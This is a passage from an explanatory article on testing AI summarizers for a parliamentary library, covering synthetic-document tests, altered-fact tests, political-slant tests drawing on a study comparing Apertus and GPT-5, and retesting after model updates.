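Roig presents RIKER as a necessary but not sufficient test, because a system that can't extract known facts from simple invented documents will fail on real ones, but a system that can may still fail. RIKER also scores short answers. A model that answers "N/A" when asked about a pet deposit may still leave an important clause out of a two-page summary when nobody has asked about that clause.

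Real policy reports contain ambiguous sentences, tables that contradict the text, and authors who disagree with each other. Texts generated from templates have none of these unless someone adds them. The BNY texts, by contrast, contain far more traps than an ordinary report. An error rate on them would be a poor guide to performance on the library's usual workload, although it could show which of two models handles hedged claims better. A model also wrote both the BNY texts and their fact lists, so the lists can contain mistakes that RIKER's database can't.

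### Changing one fact in a real report

An altered-source test keeps most of the realism. The library takes a real report, changes one number, negation or caveat, and has the model summarize both versions. Since nothing else differs, the tester knows which part of the summary should change.

With the exercise trial, the changes might be:

| Original | Altered version | What the summary should now report |
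|---|---|---|
| 12 percent fewer accidents | 21 percent fewer | the new figure |
| no effect on fractures | fewer fractures in the exercise group | the benefit |
| adults over 65 | adults over 65 who had fallen before | the narrower group |

Changing one result in a report usually requires several edits. To turn a 12 percent reduction in accidents into 21 percent, the tester also has to change the 110 accidents in the exercise group to 99 and make the confidence interval run from roughly 39 percent fewer accidents to 3 percent more. Otherwise the report contradicts itself, and a summary that gives the old figure can't fairly be counted as wrong.

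A summary that still gives the old value suggests that the model relied on something it had learned in training, or on what such studies usually find. A summary that mentions the fact in neither version has left it out, which the fact checklist should also reveal. The library should also summarize the unaltered report twice, to see how often the wording changes by itself. Suppose the relevant sentence changes in 35 of 50 altered pairs and in 5 of 50 unaltered ones. The edits then account for a difference of 60 percentage points:

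35/50 − 5/50 = 70% − 10% = 60 points

Graders still have to read the 35 changed sentences, because a change can be in the wrong direction. The library should also label the altered reports clearly and delete them afterwards, so that no member receives one.

### Asking for the same summary from different political sides

A parliamentary library serves members who disagree, and their requests will reflect their views. One may ask for a summary "for a speech against this wasteful scheme" and another for one "showing why the scheme works". The summaries can reasonably differ in emphasis, but both members need the main results and the serious caveats.

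Dandapani and colleagues included a test of this kind in their evaluation, published in July 2026, but used questions instead of summaries. Their system ran on Apertus, an open Swiss model, and they compared it with GPT-5 using the same search software. They wrote 110 questions based on World Bank documents, each in four versions. One version had a true premise, and the other three had a false premise stated neutrally, with a right-leaning aside, or with a left-leaning aside. One question, for example, assumed that a fund was paying for both on-grid and off-grid electricity, when it paid only for on-grid electricity.

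GPT-4o judged whether each answer corrected the premise:

| Version of the question | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| True premise | 13.6% | 23.6% |
| False premise, neutral | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| False premise, right-leaning | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| False premise, left-leaning | 10.9% | 26.4% |

Apertus left the false premise uncorrected in 92.7 percent of the neutral questions. The political slant had no detectable effect on either system. For Apertus, the correction rate was 0.9 points lower with the right-leaning version than with the left-leaning one (95 percent confidence interval from 7.4 lower to 5.4 higher). For GPT-5, it was 3.6 points higher (3.5 lower to 10.8 higher). These intervals do not rule out a modest bias. The researchers estimated that 110 questions gave them about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 15 points and only a 50 percent chance of detecting one of 10.

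Political wording raised GPT-5's rate of correcting the premise by an average of 10 points over neutral wording. The researchers suggest that the slant marks the claim as disputed and leads the model to check its documents again. That is plausible, but the effect was statistically significant only for the right-leaning version, and Apertus showed no clear effect.

The 92.7 percent is also hard to interpret because Apertus correctly answered only 15 of the 110 questions with a true premise, so in most cases it probably lacked the information to correct anything. Of those 15, it accepted the neutral false premise in 8, or 53 percent. For both systems, the judge also recorded more corrections in the first row of the table, where the questions contained nothing to correct, than in the neutral false version, so the label didn't measure only the correction of false claims.

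For its own test, the library could request three summaries of each of 40 reports, one neutral and one from each side, and grade all three against the same fact checklist. Take a single serious fact from each report. If it appears in both slanted summaries, or in neither, that report provides no evidence of bias. Suppose the two summaries differ for 10 reports, and in 8 of them the fact is missing from the version written for the government's side. Without any bias, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11 percent of the time:

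2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

That is weak evidence. A split of 9 to 1 would be stronger, because a model with no slant would produce a split that lopsided or more, in either direction, only 2 percent of the time (22 / 1,024). Forty reports are enough to detect a strong slant, but detecting a mild one takes a larger test.

### Testing again after every change

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and software. Dandapani and colleagues advise rerunning the same questions after any change to the model, the search system or the safeguards. For every summary, the library should record the date, the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the program that converts its PDFs to text. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the library should also run a short test on a fixed schedule.

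Using the same reports every time makes the results easy to compare, but staff will adjust the prompt until the model summarizes those reports well, and a later model may have been trained on them. The library can hold back half of its reports while staff work on the prompt, and replace some of the reports each year.

Constructed sources are easier to renew, since a program can fill the same templates with new facts. Roig generated four sets of documents this way and gave them to four models. The best models' accuracy varied by less than 2 percent from one set to the next. If the accuracy of the library's model fell by much more than that on a new set after an update, the update would be the likely cause.
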